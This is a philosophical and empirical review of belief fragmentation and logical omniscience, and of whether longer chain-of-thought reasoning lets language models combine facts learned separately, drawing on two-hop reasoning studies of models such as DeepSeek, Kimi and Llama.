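# Whether longer reasoning joins an AI system's separate beliefs and settles what it wants

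## Beliefs held apart, and desires read off behavior

Belief fragmentation is the idea, from the philosophy of mind, that an agent can have a piece of information and use it in some situations but fail to use it in others. This matters for identifying an agent's desires, because we usually infer what someone wants from what they do and what we suppose they believe. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise both issues in a new form. Many of them now write out long reasoning before they answer, which may bring together facts that a quick answer would leave apart.

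Two people working on a crossword look at a row of six squares, the first four empty and the last two holding M and T. One writes in DREA, while the other is stumped and leaves the squares blank. Yet both know the word "dreamt", can spell it, and would immediately say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in MT. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) use this example to argue that the two solvers have the same information but differ in the conditions under which they can access it. The second solver can access it when writing an essay or answering the yes-or-no question, but not when filling in the squares.

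Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare memory to a printed phone book. A book sorted by name and a book sorted by number contain the same listings, but someone who has a number and needs the name can find it in seconds in the second book, and only by reading through hundreds of pages in the first. Information in memory can likewise be easy to retrieve from one cue and hard to retrieve from another. Their character Jack, on hearing the name Beatrice Ogden, immediately says that she lives in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot produce the name.

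The second crossword solver is a problem for the standard way of modeling belief. In Bayesian decision theory, an agent's beliefs form a single probability function, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On the usual reading, the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent who obeyed them would be logically omniscient, meaning that it would believe every logical truth and everything that follows from what it believes. Real agents fall well short of this. Elga and Rayo illustrate the problem with a story in which Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr. Watson solves a logic problem by noon. The problem takes experts hours, noon is seconds away, and the answer is on a note that Watson could read with very little effort. It is clearly rational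 for him to read it, but the standard theory represents him as already certain of the solution. The effort would then gain him nothing, so the theory wrongly implies that reading the note is irrational.

Dropping the demand for coherence altogether goes too far, because then there would be nothing wrong with a man who thinks "sunny and windy" more likely than "sunny". Elga and Rayo show that no single set of probabilities can satisfy the compromise that a rational agent must respect obvious entailments but may miss the others. Suppose A obviously entails B, B obviously entails C, and so on down to Z. An agent who respects each step gives B at least as much probability as A, C at least as much as B, and so on, so Z gets at least as much as A. But many proofs are chains of obvious steps to a conclusion that is not obvious at all, so the compromise still requires a good part of logical omniscience.

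Their solution goes back to David Lewis in 1982 and Robert Stalnaker in 1984, who gave up the assumption that one body of belief guides everything a person does. A mind may instead have several belief fragments, each an internally coherent body of information that guides the agent only in some conditions. Lewis's own example, which Egan retells in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, was the geography of Princeton. Lewis once believed that the train tracks ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. Egan describes how Lewis might have acted on these beliefs. On Nassau Street, Lewis would point north at a right angle to the street, and on the train he would point north along the tracks. In either place he would also say that the street and the tracks ran parallel, and he would walk at right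 angles to get from one to the other. A coherent map of the town could explain any two of these habits, but not all three. Stalnaker thought that each of a person's actions can be rational given some coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture accounts for all of them.

Elga and Rayo do not claim that fragmentation is the only answer to the omniscience problem. One rival keeps a single belief state and restricts how it may change over time. Egan's case for fragments is the better argument because it does not depend on failures of logic, and so avoids any dispute about ideal rationality. His character Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says yes. The two questions call for the same piece of information, with no inference in between. If Lucille has a high degree of belief in it, it is hard to explain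 why she could not answer the first question, and if she has a low one, it is hard to explain why she said yes to the second.

### Reading desires off behavior

Stalnaker also tied desire to behavior, holding that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A woman hurrying to the wrong platform therefore still wants to catch her train, because she would catch it if she were right about the platform. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use a definition of the same form in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* when they ask whether language models have desires. An attributed desire, in this sense, is one that we ascribe to a system because, together with the beliefs we ascribe, it best explains how the system is disposed to act.

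The account defines desires in terms of beliefs, so a single action isn't enough to determine either. A man who maximizes expected utility carries an umbrella when the probability of rain, multiplied by how much he minds getting wet, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it. If the nuisance is 1, he may carry it because he thinks rain is unlikely (0.1) but hates getting wet (20), or because he thinks rain is as likely as not (0.5) and minds getting wet much less (4). The product is 2 in both cases, so he takes the umbrella in both.

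Philosophers call this kind of attribution holistic because the evidence bears on beliefs and desires as a package. More evidence helps. For example, the odds at which the man would bet on rain would distinguish the two packages. But more evidence is never enough by itself. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that an interpreter can rationalize any behavior if he may ascribe beliefs and preferences as bizarre as he likes, so he needs some standard for what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances. Given such a standard, a rich enough record of behavior may leave only a narrow range of belief-and-desire pairs that fit, in which case the attributed desire is determinate.

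When an agent's beliefs are fragmented, an interpreter who knows all of them must still decide which ones explain a given action. Egan relates the story of a friend whose television went dark in a power cut in the middle of a movie. The friend gave up on the movie and went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity, despite knowing that computers need power. If we explain the trip by everything the friend believed, it seems to show a wish to flip the switch on a dead machine, but if we use only the beliefs that guided the trip, it shows a wish to read email. Nobody would hesitate to choose the second explanation, partly because the friend's embarrassment supports it. The choice is harder with a less familiar kind of agent, and an interpreter who picks the wrong set of beliefs will also get the desire wrong.

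### Weights, context and chain of thought

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then revises each list layer by layer, using the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "sat" can come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. It computes the probabilities from the final list for the last token. The software then picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the longer text through the model again.

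Information can enter this process from two places, the weights and the context. The weights are the numerical settings that training adjusts. They encode what the model has learned, including the spelling of "dreamt", and ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text available to the model on a particular occasion: its instructions, the user's question, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far. A fact in the weights may or may not affect a given answer. The model may use each of two facts to answer separate questions but fail to combine them when a third question needs both, which would put it in much the same position as the second crossword solver.

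A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. This text becomes part of the context as the model writes it, so the model can use a fact from an earlier line in a later one. Users can get an ordinary model to write a chain of thought by asking it to work step by step. Developers train reasoning models to write a long one before answering, usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to rewarded attempts.

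"Longer reasoning" can mean a larger reasoning budget or a greater natural length, and what an experiment can establish depends on which is meant. The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning that a user or experimenter allows or requests, for instance by capping tokens or choosing a higher setting. Natural length is how long the model happens to reason on a given run under a fixed budget. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same question at the same setting may produce forty lines on one run and four hundred on the next.

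If an experimenter raises only the reasoning budget and the model's choices change, the larger budget is a likely cause, although the model may not use all of it. Comparing runs that naturally differ in length gives weaker evidence. A run may be long because the question was hard, or because the model started badly and had to backtrack, and either of these could also affect the choice.

### On what terms a model believes or wants

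Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires, and Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find no consensus even about belief. In *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach, on which a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes good sense of its behavior. Wilder recommends the paper for its account of how such ideas might apply to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein see strong evidence that models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that their outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have.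 If they are right, a chain of thought does not literally state anything. It would still alter what the model goes on to write, and one could still ask which beliefs and desires would best predict the result. Used this way, "belief" and "desire" describe patterns in behavior and leave open whether the model has a mind.

Fragmentation fits the thin sense well. Elga and Rayo's theory is neutral about what goes on inside an agent. They illustrate this with a cantina full of alien species whose minds work quite differently but who may have the same information available for the same purpose. Calling a model's beliefs fragmented therefore means saying which information guides which behavior, which doesn't require finding separate compartments in the weights. Looking inside the model may not show whether its beliefs are fragmented anyway. Researchers often use probes, small classifiers trained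 to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Friedman and Duede doubt that such a probe could reveal a fragmented belief, since each context might bring out a different belief, and they recommend watching behavior across many contexts.

Some evidence suggests that the thin sense is useful. Wilder describes work with his student Khurram Yamin on simple decision problems, in which a model faces one unknown fact and chooses among a few actions. The model's belief should sum up all its information about that fact, so once we know the belief, learning the fact should not help us predict the model's action any better. Strong models nearly meet this condition. But tasks this small give a model's beliefs little chance to conflict, and Wilder wants to see the idea tested in more complicated settings.

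He also asks whether the beliefs belong to the model alone, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with an entire conversation behind it. If no single set of beliefs and desires could explain the choices a model makes under two different prompts, one may describe it as simulating two agents or as one agent with inconsistent beliefs. It makes sense to keep the model and its instructions fixed when comparing short and long reasoning, so that a change of character caused by the prompt is not mistaken for an effect of the reasoning.

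Suppose Egan's friend had stopped on the stairs to think. If the friend had remembered that the computer was dead too and reached for a phone, an observer would have had better evidence that the friend wanted to read email. But the friend might equally have remembered that the inbox held only work, and gone to bed. The friend's beliefs would still have come together, but the observer would have ascribed a different desire, perhaps with no more confidence than before. A model that reasons at length therefore raises two questions. Does the reasoning produce integration, so that information from separate fragments can be used together in one conclusion or choice? If it does, do the desires we attribute to the model become more determinate, or merely different?

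## A formal model of thinking as integration

We need an exact account of what it would mean for reasoning to bring scattered information together, and Elga and Rayo offer one for human thinkers. In their decision theory, each fragment of a mind has its own probabilities, and a train of thought is a series of changes to those probabilities.

### Why one set of probabilities is not enough

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. An agent respects an entailment from A to B if she is at least as confident of B as of A. As the chain from A to Z showed, an agent with a single set of credences who respects every obvious entailment must also respect the less obvious ones they add up to. If she is certain of the first line of a proof, she must also be certain of the last, even if the proof is a thousand lines long and nobody has discovered it yet. This holds whichever steps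 we count as obvious, as long as a chain of them can lead to something that isn't.

Several earlier attempts to weaken the standard theory required either too much logical ability of agents or too little, as Skipper and Bjerring describe in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that an agent's credences cover only a small language suited to the problem she is working on. But even a language with a handful of simple sentences, plus "and", "or" and "not", contains logical truths too complicated for anyone to recognize. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an agent may treat as possible whatever she does not know to be false. Because he set no minimum for what she has to know, she could miss even the most trivial entailments.

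Elga and Rayo keep the laws of probability but give up the assumption that an agent has only one set of credences.

### Rows, choices and the sentences in view

The model represents an agent's state of mind with an access table. Each row lists a condition in which she might have to choose and a probability function representing the information available to her in that condition. The stumped crossword solver, for example, has one row for when the word "dreamt" is on her mind and another for when it is not, and only the first row gives its spelling a high probability. An agent facing a choice should maximize expected utility using the probabilities in the row for her current condition. If her table has only one row, this is the standard expected utility rule.

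The rule assesses a choice by the information the agent is using, even if she has better information in another row. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, objects that an agent can follow this rule and still go wrong. If he has promised to pick up his children from school but the promise is not on his mind, he maximizes expected utility by carrying on with his work. He has still made a mistake, because he ought to have had the promise in mind.

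Each row obeys the laws of probability in full, but this doesn't require logical omniscience, because the probabilities in a row attach to sets of possible worlds and not to sentences. Every world where it is sunny and windy is a world where it is sunny, so no row can make it more probable that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But whether the sentence "it is sunny and windy" is true also depends on what "and" means. In some possible worlds "and" works differently, and a row may not rule them all out. The model therefore represents a gap in someone's logic as uncertainty about how "and", "or" and "not" work in particular sentences. Elga and Rayo accept that some logical mistakes are not about words. They agree that when the logician Gottlob Frege went wrong about his own system, he had false beliefs about mathematical objects.

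Logical competence then requires an agent to have the right information about the sentences she is attending to, which Elga and Rayo call the salient ones. If A and B are both salient, her current row must be certain that:

- "not A" is true exactly when A is not true;
- "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of them is true;
- "A and B" is true exactly when both are true.

She does not need this information about sentences that are not salient. Let S stand for "it is sunny", W for "it is windy" and R for a third sentence. Suppose she is attending to S and to "W and R", which she treats as a single unit. She must then see that "S and (W and R)" entails "W and R", but she need not see that "W and R" entails R, because R by itself is not salient. Elga and Rayo compare this to looking at a forest without looking at each of its trees, though they concede that R probably would be salient in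 a sentence this short.

The theory avoids the chaining argument because a competent agent has to respect each obvious entailment only in some row. The steps of a long proof may be spread over many rows, so no single probability function has to respect them all. Frege understood his own logical system and could see each obvious consequence of his axioms when he attended to it. But he did not see that the axioms led to a contradiction until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him and pointed out the instance that produced it.

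The requirement is still fairly strong. Elga and Rayo prove that it is equivalent to making the agent's credences in salient sentences, and in simple combinations of them, obey these laws:

- P(not A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Imposing the same laws on all sentences would require logical omniscience. Even the limited version can be too strict, as the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci showed Elga and Rayo with a poker example. A player about to receive a card has in mind the sentences "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". She gives them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, and gives 1/52 to the card being the ace of hearts. Under the limited version, she must immediately give exactly 16/52 to "the card is an ace or a heart", though we would often excuse a player who hadn't yet done the sum. Elga and Rayo accept the point, and expect that what is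 obvious to real people will be too messy for a neat formula.

### Watson's bet

So far the theory describes a mind at a single moment. To model thinking, Elga and Rayo add a rule for shifts in attention. Whenever an agent starts attending to new sentences, the obvious logical information about them becomes available, and every row of her table updates on it. If the new information is O, a row's probability for any claim X changes from P(X) to P(X and O) divided by P(O). This update rules out the worlds where "and", "or" and "not" don't follow their usual logical rules in those sentences, and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds.

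Moriarty, who earlier threatened Watson with a bomb, now sends an associate to offer him a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

If Watson's credence in the sentence is p, and he values every pound equally, the bet is worth 100p − 5 pounds to him on average, so it is attractive at any credence above 0.05. But the sentence is a contradiction, so he would certainly lose his £5.

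Elga and Rayo construct a table for Watson to prove that he can meet the competence requirement without seeing this at once. They start with probabilities that treat the truth of every sentence, simple or complex, as a separate toss of a fair coin, then add the obvious information about whichever sentences are salient. If n sentences are salient, and at least one part of Moriarty's sentence is not among them, the whole sentence has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ. When Watson attends only to the sentence as a whole, its probability is at least 1/2, and the bet looks worth £45 or more. With four salient sentences, the minimum is 1/16, so he should still accept.

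Moriarty is counting on Watson to make a snap decision, but Watson thinks it over. Elga and Rayo spell out the first two steps of Watson's reasoning, and the rest follow the same pattern.

| Watson attends to | The information this makes available | What he can now conclude |
|---|---|---|
| S; not W | "S and not W" is true exactly when both are true | No conclusion yet about the left half |
| S and not W; S | "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when at least one is true | The left half is true exactly when S is |
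| W; S | "W and S" and "S and W" are each true exactly when both W and S are | The two orderings are equivalent |
| W and S | "not (W and S)" is true exactly when "W and S" is not | This part is true unless W and S are both true |
| S and W; W | "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when at least one is true | This part is true exactly when W is |
| not (W and S); (S and W) or W | The right half is true exactly when both are true | The right half is true exactly when W is true and S is not |
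| The left half; the right half | The whole sentence is true exactly when both halves are | The whole sentence requires S to be both true and not true |

In the second step, if S is true, the left half is true because it ends with "or S". If S is false, "S and not W" is also false, so the left half is false. The fifth step works the same way with W. After the last step, Moriarty's sentence has a probability of 0 in every row of Watson's table. The bet is then worth minus £5, so Watson declines it.

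Watson learned nothing new about the world. Each piece of information was already available to him when he attended to the right parts of the sentence. By attending to those parts in turn, he made all the pieces available at once, which is a precise form of integration.

As it stands, though, the rule spreads only logical information, so it would not by itself have corrected Lewis's picture of Princeton. Thinking about the sentence "the street and the tracks are parallel" could give every row more information about "and", but it would not copy the direction of the tracks from one row to another. Thinking can still make ordinary facts available, because a change of attention can move the agent to a different row. If the stumped solver runs through words ending in T and happens on "dreamt", she moves to the row that includes its spelling. But a full account of integration would also need a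 rule for sharing ordinary facts between rows.

### Deciding what to think about

When Moriarty's associate makes the offer, Watson can accept, refuse, or think first. Elga and Rayo treat thinking as an option with an expected utility, like the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that his credence in the sentence is 0.5 and that he expects a few moments' thought to settle whether it is true. Betting immediately is worth £45 on average. If he thinks first, he expects an equal chance of betting and gaining £95 or refusing and losing nothing, which averages £47.50. Thinking is therefore worthwhile if the time and effort cost him less than £2.50.

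The same reasoning applies to each step. Watson might look at a new part of the sentence, return to a part he has already dealt with, or think about a pleasant childhood memory. If his current row makes it likely that only the new part will bring new insight, and he cares enough about the money, he should look at that part. A series of such choices will eventually lead him to the contradiction.

Watson does not have to perform these calculations himself. He could hardly work out the value of attending to a particular sentence without already attending to it. Elga and Rayo therefore present expected utility as a standard that a theorist uses to judge Watson's choices from outside.

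The model may still face a regress. Deciding whether to think may itself take thought, which has its own downsides and benefits. If Watson has to weigh those as well, he must think about whether to think about whether to think, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman named a 1991 paper after this difficulty, *How to Decide How to Decide How to ...*. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that at some point an agent must pick an option without weighing the downsides of picking it, and they leave the problem open. The problem is less pressing if Watson is assessed from outside, since a good habit of attention could meet the standard without any calculation. But assessing him this way does not explain how he acquired the habit, or how he could improve a bad one.

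### The idealizations

In this model, Watson never loses a piece of logical information once it has become available. Elga and Rayo assume this for simplicity and think the model could do without it. Watson's steps are also always correct, because the information that attention makes available is always true. He may be slow or look in the wrong place, but he never drops a "not" or misreads an "or" as an "and".

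The model's strongest assumption is that every update reaches every row. Anything Watson works out while considering the bet is then available to him for any other purpose, including conversation at breakfast the next day. Egan thinks this is far too demanding. The example works even if the update reaches only the row that guides Watson's decision about the bet. Egan would rather drop the requirement or grade thinkers by how widely their insights spread. Elga and Rayo themselves suspect that a more general model would exempt some rows.

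Egan's suggestion is better for comparing short and long reasoning. People often work something out in one setting and fail to use it in another, and language models can fall short of all three assumptions. A graded test lets us say that a line of reasoning joined information for one choice without claiming that it unified the whole system.

Egan also worries that access tables might explain nothing. Whatever an agent does in a given condition, we can write a row that makes it rational, so the table merely redescribes her behavior. Elga and Rayo respond that the conditions should be fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them reasonably systematically. This standard rules out a table with a separate row for every action, though it leaves much to the theorist's judgment.

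### Counting steps instead of dividing the mind

Skipper and Bjerring try to explain limited deduction without fragments. Like Elga and Rayo, they conclude that any useful set of logical requirements on a single state of mind ends up requiring full logical omniscience. They therefore place the requirements on how the state can change. In their model, an agent can carry out at most n steps of inference, and a sentence is within her reach if she can derive it from what she already accepts in n steps or fewer.

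Suppose her only rule is that a conjunction entails each of its parts. She can derive "A and B" from "(A and B) and (A and B)" in one step, and A from "A and B" in one step. Getting from the first sentence to A takes two steps, so if n is 1, she can make each inference separately but not both in sequence. Because reachability does not chain as credences do, she can be competent without being omniscient. An agent with n = 0 can infer nothing, and as n grows without limit, an agent with a complete set of rules can infer everything that follows.

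To fit this into a theory of probability, they let the agent spread her credence over impossible worlds as well as possible ones. An impossible world in their sense is any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences. One such world might contain "if A then B" and "not B" but lack "not A", which follows from them. A step of reasoning can replace this world with a fuller one that adds "not A", or with one that adds "not B or C", which also follows but may be of no use. The fuller world inherits the probability of the one it replaces. After some n-step process, the agent's credence in a sentence can therefore equal the total probability of the worlds from which it follows in n steps or fewer.

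The theory improves on the access table by making the amount of reasoning explicit. It also distinguishes what an agent would conclude after some sequence of n steps from what she would conclude after every such sequence, so it allows for a thinker who uses up her steps on the wrong inferences. But before she reasons, nothing prevents her from being more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny". Her competence lies entirely in what she could go on to infer. Elga and Rayo regard the theory as a serious alternative and suggest that their own account of obviousness could supply some of the constraints it needs.

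The alternative is worse at explaining the cases that first made fragments attractive. Lucille could answer one question about the youngest von Trapp child but not the other, even though getting from one answer to the other takes no inference. A limit on the number of inference steps therefore does not explain the difference.

### Omniscience inside a fragment

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that dividing a mind into fragments does not remove logical omniscience, because each fragment is still a set of logically possible worlds. For example, a first-year logic student might have a few premises in one fragment, along with the rule that if "A" and "if A then B" are true, "B" is true. She also recognizes which sentences the rule applies to. The premises are true and the rule holds for all sentences in every world her fragment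 leaves open, so the first consequence is true in all those worlds, as is every later step of any proof that uses the rule. She therefore counts as knowing every step, however long the proof is.

A defender of fragments could deny that the premises and the rule are ever in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang reply that a mind divided this finely would lose its basic competence. Someone who accepted "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" might not conclude that there are many fountains in Rome. The defender might instead say that the student knows the general rule but fails to notice that a particular inference is an instance of it. People do make this mistake, usually because they have not grasped the structure of a sentence. But the student understands every sentence involved, so the failure would need another explanation.

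Elga and Rayo have a more specific defense, because their requirement covers only salient sentences. If a distant conclusion isn't salient, the student need not see that it follows. Bjerring and Tang find this hard to accept for short steps. If A, B and "A and B" are all salient to someone, Bjerring and Tang see no reason why the slightly longer "B and (A and B)" should not be salient too. And if each small addition is salient once its parts are, the chain of short steps again leads to the distant conclusion.

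The objection does not show that the formal model is inconsistent, since the proof about Watson's table establishes that he can satisfy the competence requirement and still find Moriarty's sentence fairly probable. The trouble comes from adding a fully general rule to a single row. Elga and Rayo could say that knowing such a rule means being ready to apply it in one case after another, which depends on the whole table, rather than being certain of the general statement in any one row. Bjerring and Tang consider a similar suggestion and respond that a student who is ready to apply the rule can surely know the general statement too. This seems right. A student who has just written the rule on the board has it available for at least some purposes, but she may still fail to see what follows from it because she has not done the work of applying it. That failure is difficult to represent as a division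 between two bodies of belief.

### Limits on processing and retrieval

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* turns this observation into a rival theory. It explains failures of access by how a system transforms its representations, without assuming that the system has more than one set of beliefs. Its main example is a machine that takes in two formulas and applies a rule of inference to the first. If the machine turns the first formula into the second within a fixed time, it reports that the first entails the second. If it runs out of time, it halts. Such a machine may get from formula 1 to formula 2 in time, and from formula 2 to formula 3, but not from 1 to 3. Explaining this behavior doesn't require two sets of beliefs, and no coherent probability function requires the machine to report the longer entailment.

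A second machine, adapted from Stalnaker, shows that connecting information can also hide it. One component detects whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. The machine can indicate whether their sum is even only if a third component compares the two outputs. But the machine then gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones, so an observer can no longer tell from the output whether each number is odd or even.

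The article also challenges the standard description of Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. Suppose that one of his fragments contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east–west and that the tracks ran parallel to it. On that description, a fragment contains everything that follows from it, so this one also contained the belief that the tracks did not run north–south. Lewis should then have acted on that belief in some situations, for example by denying that the tracks ran north–south. But someone in his position might never do so, because he had not yet drawn the conclusion.

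A defender of access tables can answer both examples by dividing the conditions more finely. The table can have a separate row for being asked whether formula 1 entails formula 3, in which the answer is not available. This gives the right predictions, but repeating it for every failure would turn the table into the long list of separate dispositions that Elga and Rayo want to avoid. The processing account has a different drawback, which is that applying it to a real mind requires evidence about how that mind works, whereas we can stipulate how an imaginary machine works. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* does not supply that evidence, and it also leaves open which kinds of access are enough for belief.

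The two approaches can be combined despite the dispute, because an access table records which information guides which choices and a processing account explains why. Stalnaker used both, attributing some failures to fragmentation and others to a shortage of computation.

In his 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz also treats such failures as problems of access, but he asks for a broader theory than any of these. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. If a two-digit number has digits a and b, it equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Schwarz says that his daughter already knew every step. Similarly, when he makes a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate two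 moves later, he knows how every piece can move but has failed to put the information together.

Schwarz does not think impossible worlds help with such cases. If he thought his chess move was safe, he should have taken some impossible situation to be possible, but he cannot find a plausible candidate. It was not, for instance, one in which his opponent's bishop could not move. He considers fragments more promising but still too crude, because a typical person can put two or three facts together and fails only with seven or eight. Elga and Rayo's rule of inference describes how information builds up over a train of thought, but their thinker never forgets anything, so the eighth fact is as easy to add as the second. Skipper and Bjerring can choose an n that produces the failure, but they do not say where the limit comes from.

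Schwarz wants a model of how an agent retrieves information in the form a task requires from a memory that stores it in many forms. Retrieval might fail because converting one form into another is too hard, or because the memory is poorly indexed. He offers this as a direction for research and doubts that a simple general model is bound to exist.

Why someone failed to reach a conclusion affects how much further thinking helps. Someone who stopped one step short needs only to continue. Another person may have the missing fact in memory, but if nothing in her train of thought brings it to mind, she may take a hundred more steps without finding it, then recall it immediately when asked the right question.

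## How written steps connect facts a model learned separately

A language model may know who directed *Jaws* and when Steven Spielberg was born, yet give the wrong year if asked when the director of *Jaws* was born. This is a two-hop question, one that requires joining two facts through a middle term it leaves out (here, Spielberg). Two-hop questions are a simple test of integration because researchers can check that a model has each fact before asking it to combine them.

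Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, ran this test on open models, whose developers publish the weights. They took chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations with a single answer each, such as "director", "father" and "birth year". The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and a chain counted only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron still correctly answered only 37–64% of questions that joined two facts from memory, and at most 12% of those that joined four or more. When the prompt stated the facts, all three models correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of three-fact questions.

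A model can answer correctly without joining separate facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the training text often mentions her and that country together, or because it is a common answer. To rule out such shortcuts, Detkov and colleagues discarded any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbors in the chain, or in which an earlier name contained a later one. When they put the facts in the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name so the model could not rely on memory. They also mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start.

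The models struggled with long chains even when the prompt contained all the facts. Kimi's accuracy from the prompt alone fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek did no better than chance by five hops, and Nemotron by six. The models did best when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use memory as well. They then answered 36–71% of six-hop questions correctly, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone.

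Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a list of connections among 50–60 randomly labeled points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbor of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time, and the other models followed the same pattern. The two-step result looks much worse than the result for Wikidata facts in the prompt, probably because a Wikidata question specifies which relation to follow at each step. Points in the list have about three neighbors on average, so the model must choose a route and check that it has not ended at a direct neighbor.

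Smaller models can fail on even simpler material. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and tested them before any training to make them assistants. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing on the question that followed would score 33%. The largest standard models scored about 50%, but lost most of this advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, also found that language models tend to guess when the prompt includes distracting premises. The high scores in *ImplicitHop* for facts in the prompt therefore apply to capable recent models, not to language models in general.

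*ImplicitHop* includes no runs with reasoning on, but other studies compare models with and without it. In *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025), the Qwen3 models answered separate sub-questions about equally well with reasoning on or off, but did much better with it on when questions combined them. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about dates and the order of events. After checking that a model reliably knew every fact involved, they found that a chain of thought cut the remaining failures by a factor of three to five.

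### Why the middle term can arrive too late

In a single pass through a model, information cannot return to an earlier layer. To answer the question about *Jaws* immediately, the model must identify Spielberg from the description early enough for later layers to find his birth year. If it identifies him at layer 20 but looks up birth years at layer 10, it has the name too late to use it in the lookup. In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues traced many two-hop failures to this kind of timing problem.

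Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether timing was the whole explanation. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts.) Each set linked three names. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 of the 693 sets, the training data also included a question that joined the two facts, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both immediate and step-by-step answers, so the models had practice at joining facts. For the other 243 sets, it included only the separate facts.

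The models learned all the separate facts perfectly. On questions that joined two facts from the 243 sets, they did well with a chain of thought but no better than chance without one. Timing alone should not cause a complete failure, because if the facts were scattered at random across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and the models should have answered about half the questions.

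Balesni and colleagues then stored the facts in the order the model needed them, confining the marriage facts to roughly the first twelve layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplace facts to the next twelve. The model's immediate answers were still close to chance. They also trained it to form an internal representation of the middle term at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training examples, but not for new ones.

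One hypothesis is that the model learned different representations of the name linking two facts, one for when the name is an output and another for when it is an input. "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay", while "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay". Learning these facts doesn't require the representation produced by one lookup to work as the input to another.

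Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They divided a set of symbolic facts into two groups and trained an eight-layer model on them from scratch. The model learned every fact separately, but it practiced two-hop questions made only from facts in one group. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in the practice questions, even if the first had not. If it had learned the second fact only in isolation, its accuracy stayed near chance throughout training.

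Zhang and colleagues located the middle term at layer 5. To check that the model used it, they replaced its representation with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, but later the model often still answered correctly, so by then it represented the entity in much the same way wherever it appeared. The obstacle was therefore the second lookup. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to turn that answer into a word, which they can learn to do without learning the fact.

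Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving only the upper layers extra training on the isolated facts, presenting each fact in the internal form that the lower layers would produce. The model then did substantially better on the questions it had been failing, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions.

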